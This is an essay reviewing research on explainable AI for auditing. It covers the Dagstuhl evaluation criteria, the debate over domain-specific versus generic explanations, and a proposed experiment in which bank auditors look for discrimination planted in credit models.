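Zhang and colleagues then ask how feasible each goal is, by checking whether it has a clear definition, a formal statement, an algorithm and a way to measure success. They find that researchers can already formalise and measure the faithfulness of an explanation. But apart from fairness, researchers have hardly explored how an explanation could demonstrate that a system has a required property. This gap leads to four research tasks:

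- Regulators and researchers work out the minimum requirements that a system must meet.
- Researchers establish which explanation methods can reveal which properties of a system.
- They build mechanisms for discovering and verifying facts about a system's internal properties.
- They test what makes an explanation understandable and effective for auditors.

The first task is the most valuable because it puts the criterion before the explanation. However, one part of the graph is too strong, because auditors don't always need an explanation to establish a property of a system. New York's hiring audits, for example, measure selection rates directly. Zhang and colleagues present their graph as one of many possible analyses, so others can correct this without giving up the method. The graph also covers legal audits in general, so specialists would still have to redraw it for lending or medicine.

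### The Dagstuhl criteria for an audit

Over four days in spring 2025, 20 researchers met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, to discuss how to evaluate explanations. They came from universities, research institutes and company laboratories, and none listed an audit firm or a regulator as an affiliation. Stumpf, Teso and Daly, in *Explainability in Focus*, summarise the results, which include criteria specifically for auditing:

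- Actual understanding: the auditor should understand the system.
- Fidelity and stability: the explanations should track the system's decisions truthfully and reliably.
- Coverage: as few of the system's decisions as possible should go unexplained.
- Self-reported trust: auditors should consider that they trust the system.

Most audit criteria concern the whole system, so the participants consider global explanations most helpful. A local explanation can still reveal that something is wrong.

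An auditor's impression of having understood the system is not enough to meet the first criterion. Researchers can ask auditors to predict what the system will do, then compare the accuracy of those predictions with how well the auditors think they understand it. This comparison would have identified the data scientists who were confident about charts they had misread.

On fidelity, Stumpf and colleagues mention a distinction between sufficient and comprehensive explanations. A sufficient explanation gives the smallest set of factors that would lead to the same decision, while a comprehensive one includes every critical factor. Suppose a lender refuses everyone with a low income and everyone from a certain ethnic group. The lender can then explain the refusal of a low-income member of that group by income alone. This explanation is sufficient, and an auditor who kept the income low and varied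 the other inputs would confirm that a low income always leads to a refusal. But it conceals the lender's use of ethnicity, so an auditor looking for a forbidden factor needs a comprehensive explanation.

Coverage raises the question of how many local explanations are enough. If an auditor draws 300 applicants at random, gets a faithful, comprehensive explanation for each, and ethnicity appears in none of the explanations, the auditor can be 95% confident that ethnicity affects fewer than about 1% of decisions.

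The participants ruled out two other common measures: how well a person and an AI system perform together, and how much the person relies on the system's advice. This makes sense because a lending auditor doesn't use the model to approve loans. But an auditor's task is to find violations, and the list has no measure of how well they do it. An auditor could understand exactly how a model uses the neighbourhood score, have faithful explanations for every applicant, and still pass a discriminatory lender because she never checked who lives where.

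### Whether the auditor should trust the system

Trust should not be one of the criteria for judging explanations. An auditor has to find out whether a system deserves trust, and if the system discriminates, a good explanation should make the auditor trust it less. Scoring explanations by how much trust they produce would rank a reassuring explanation of a bad system above an accurate one.

Trust is also hard to measure. Stumpf and colleagues state that there is no distinct way to measure users' trust in a system, and that a widely used questionnaire tends to measure other concepts too. Krutský and colleagues, who also considered what auditors need, list faithfulness, scalability and verifiability as requirements for checking compliance, but not trust. They call an explanation verifiable if an expert can compare it with existing knowledge. A heatmap that highlights a hospital marker is verifiable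 because a radiologist can see that the marker has nothing to do with pneumonia.

Perhaps the participants meant that auditors must be willing to stand behind their conclusions. That confidence in the findings would be worth measuring, as long as researchers check whether it is justified. They could ask an auditor for the probability that a lender breaks a certain rule and score the answer by its squared error. An auditor who says 90% gets a penalty of (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the lender does break the rule, and 0.9² = 0.81 if it doesn't. Stumpf and colleagues mention bets on a model's outputs as a way to measure trust, and auditors could bet on their own findings instead.

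An audit does depend on other people trusting the auditor. Verma and colleagues connect this trust with professionalism and independence, neither of which requires the auditor to trust the system.

### A hiring system as a test case

The Dagstuhl participants applied their criteria to an imaginary system that reads job applications and decides who gets an interview. They considered what applicants, hiring managers, job centre staff and "watchdogs", such as a union or a company's ethics department, would need to judge whether the system is fair.

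| Information | Who would use it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of the prediction | Everyone | Judge individual predictions |
| Importance of each input | Managers and watchdogs | See whether the system uses protected attributes |
| Counterfactuals | Applicants, perhaps job centre staff | Learn what would change the decision |
| Distance from an "ideal" applicant | Anyone assessing fairness | See what kind of person the system prefers |

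All four are generic methods, but the last could come close to a domain-specific explanation. If the ideal applicant has worked without a break since graduating, a union official may immediately think of women who took maternity leave. A ranking that puts "months since last job" in fourth place is less likely to suggest this. The official would still need to find out how many women the preference excludes and whether the job justifies that preference.

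The proposed experiment is less useful for auditing. Participants in an online study would each take a role, such as job applicant, and see one of six interface designs. They would then fill in a questionnaire, in that role, about how well the system does its job. The researchers would measure perceived fairness, satisfaction, understanding and trust, and separately calculate the fidelity, stability and coverage of the explanations.

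This design doesn't require the hiring system to be unfair in a way the researchers know about. A study that used it could therefore show which interface makes the system look fair, but not which one helps people notice that it isn't. The participants came closer to a suitable design in two other examples, on tumour classification and intensive care, which both include a group that gets no explanation.

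Stumpf and colleagues conclude, for several reasons, that "auditing requires explanations that XAI does not yet provide". Security depends partly on where the training data came from. In lending, nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. Fairness can also depend on whether people received adequate information or whether the whole decision process is designed to be fair, and current methods can't establish either.

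No explanation of a model, even a future one, could fill most of these gaps, so researchers would be mistaken to build explanations for that purpose. To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, a bank could lend to a small random sample of them. To check what applicants were told, an auditor has to read the letters they were sent.

### The case for foundations first

*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) argues that the field already has too many explanation methods, and that researchers have been developing them before deciding what an explanation is for and how to tell whether it works. The confusion could get worse if every sector now commissioned its own methods.

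They support this with a survey of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. A language model answered 20 questions about each paper, and it agreed with the researchers on 88% of a sample of 25 answers. 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what the explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study.

They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Respondents often chose a method because it was easy to implement (53%) or popular (47%), and less often because it was backed by rigorous research (29%). About 44% said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 76% found the methods at least moderately helpful. Only about 9% had used explanations to comply with regulations, so the survey shows more about model development than about audits.

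Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that explainability lacks the clear signal of progress that deep learning had, when researchers could see predictions getting better. This is their reply to defenders of new methods, who can point out that deep learning also advanced by trial and error long before anyone had a good theory of it.

This is a convincing objection to the manifesto's call for domain-specific models, which lacks a measure of success. It is weaker against work on audits, where researchers can plant violations and count how many the auditors find. XAudit, which Moshkovitz co-wrote, follows the rival view's recommended order of work by defining the property to audit before comparing explanations.

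The two sides also agree more than their slogans suggest. Moshkovitz and colleagues don't want to stop developing methods, and they reject a universal benchmark because tasks and readers differ between fields. They propose treating properties such as stability as hypotheses and testing whether a better score leads to better results on a particular task. For an audit, the natural order would be to write the criterion, find a way to score auditors on it, and then build an explanation. If an existing method does well enough, nobody needs to build a new one.

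### What specialisation costs

Producing explanations in a field's own terms takes time from experts in the field, as the dermatology audit did. Longo and colleagues note that most methods for explaining concepts need a dataset of human-defined concepts, which may not exist for a given field and is expensive to collect. If the experts' concepts are incomplete or inaccurate, the explanations will be too.

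Beaudouin and colleagues distinguish seven kinds of cost. They expect design costs to be high because each application, and sometimes each country, may need its own approach. Other costs include storing records of decisions, revealing trade secrets and slowing innovation. They also count a loss of flexibility, since people who explain a decision implicitly commit themselves to applying the same rule next time. That commitment helps an auditor. If a lender says it refused someone because of a low income, the auditor can test that claim on the next applicant.

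Specialised explanations also make sectors harder to compare. If an employer explains its system in terms of career histories and a lender in terms of repayment risk, an authority that supervises both may be unable to tell which system is better understood. Terminology is already a problem. At Dagstuhl, Timo Speith presented a review of 160 publications that had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating XAI systems, with many overlapping terms. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues see common standards as a way to evaluate different systems on the same basis. The simplest solution would be to let the content of explanations vary but score them all in the same way, for example by their fidelity and by how many planted violations they help auditors find.

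The most worrying drawback of explanations built for a particular field is that experts can overlook a pattern their field has no word for. Longo and colleagues warn that AI systems may come to use concepts that are impossible to convey to people. The problem can also arise with ordinary patterns. A hiring system might respond to the layout of a CV, which an explanation limited to skills, education and experience would leave out.

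An auditor can at least measure how much an explanation leaves out. Suppose someone describes 1,000 applicants using only the explanation's terms, and a simple model predicts 900 of the hiring system's decisions from these descriptions. The auditor should then look closely at the other 100 decisions, which the terms don't account for. If most of the applicants rejected in those 100 decisions come from one ethnic group, the auditor has a lead that the experts' vocabulary would have hidden. This check can still miss a pattern that closely follows one of the factors the explanation names.

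### A study that would test the agenda

The disagreement about domain-specific explanations is partly empirical, and an experiment with working auditors could address it. Lending would be a good field to start with. Its inputs already have names, so generic explanations should do fairly well, and beating them would be a difficult test for a domain-specific explanation. Skin images would be too easy a test because heatmaps are easy to beat.

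The researchers would recruit bank examiners and internal auditors who check lending for discrimination. Park and colleagues chose students to approximate ordinary users who audit AI systems. That was reasonable for their purpose, but students can't show what a lending specialist would do with a lending explanation.

Next, the researchers would train eight credit models and write down the criteria each must meet, including which inputs a lender may use even though they differ between groups. Four models would violate a criterion, and the other four would contain something that looks suspicious but is allowed.

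| Number of models | What the researchers plant | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ethnicity code that lowers scores only for applicants with high incomes | Violation |
| 1 | A neighbourhood score that stands in for ethnicity and barely improves accuracy | Violation |
| 1 | Two permitted inputs that reveal ethnicity only in combination | Violation |
| 1 | The keyboard language on the applicant's phone, used as a proxy for ethnicity | Violation |
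| 2 | An ethnicity code with no effect, correlated with an input that the criteria allow | No violation |
| 2 | A credit history score that differs between groups but is allowed | No violation |

Before the study begins, the researchers would confirm each violation by changing the inputs directly and measuring the effect. A separate team of lending specialists would design the domain-specific explanations without knowing which violations the researchers had planted, because otherwise they could build explanations that point to the answers. A ranking of inputs would list keyboard language by name, but an explanation in lending terms might leave it out, so including this input tests whether the domain-specific explanations miss a violation.

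Researchers would randomly assign each auditor to one of three groups. The first would get no explanation, the second a SHAP ranking for each applicant, and the third the domain-specific explanation. All three would get the same criteria, past decisions, population data and number of queries. If only the third group had population data, a better result might come from the data rather than the explanation.

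Studies of explanations need a comparison group that works without them. Chen and Talwalkar (2023) report in *Are model explanations useful in practice?* that explanations didn't help people match papers with peer reviewers, and the fraud analysts at the online shop did no better with them. Few studies compare different explanations with each other. Longo and colleagues cite a survey in which only 36 of 127 studies of counterfactual methods involved human evaluation, and 7% of those tested alternative approaches.

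Every auditor would examine four randomly chosen models, with up to half a day for each, and know that some might be innocent. The researchers would score three things:

- Violations found: the share of faulty models for which the auditor names the right violation and gives evidence that a colleague can reproduce.
- False alarms: the share of innocent models that the auditor accuses.
- Time: the hours the auditor needs to reach a verdict, with the specialists' time for preparing the explanations reported separately.

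False alarms matter as much as correct detections. Suppose auditors with one explanation find 60% of violations and accuse 10% of innocent lenders, while those with another find 70% and accuse 40%. If ten of 100 lenders break the rules, the first group correctly accuses six lenders and wrongly accuses nine. The second correctly accuses seven but wrongly accuses 36.

The main practical difficulty would be recruiting enough auditors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a group that finds 40% of violations and one that finds 60%, the researchers would need about 95 audits of faulty models in each group. If each auditor reviewed two faulty models on average, that would take about 48 auditors per group, or 144 across the three groups. The actual number would be somewhat higher because verdicts from the same person aren't independent. A pilot with about 12 auditors per group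 could detect only a very large difference, such as 30% versus 70%.

The researchers could recruit fewer auditors if each one worked with all three kinds of explanation, just as each participant in Park and colleagues' study worked both with and without AI aids. But an auditor who has seen a lending explanation that checks who lives in a neighbourhood may later make the same check without one. Recruiting more auditors and giving each only one kind of explanation would be safer.

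If the domain-specific group finds more violations than the SHAP group without more false alarms, the agenda has its first direct support, and supervisors can decide whether the gain is worth the specialists' time. If both groups do no better than auditors without explanations, supervisors should spend the money on data and query access. The lending explanation might also help with neighbourhoods but lead auditors to miss the keyboard language, in which case they might need both that explanation and a plain ranking of every input. None of these results would settle the question for medicine, where the inputs are pixels and a generic explanation may have no named inputs to rank.
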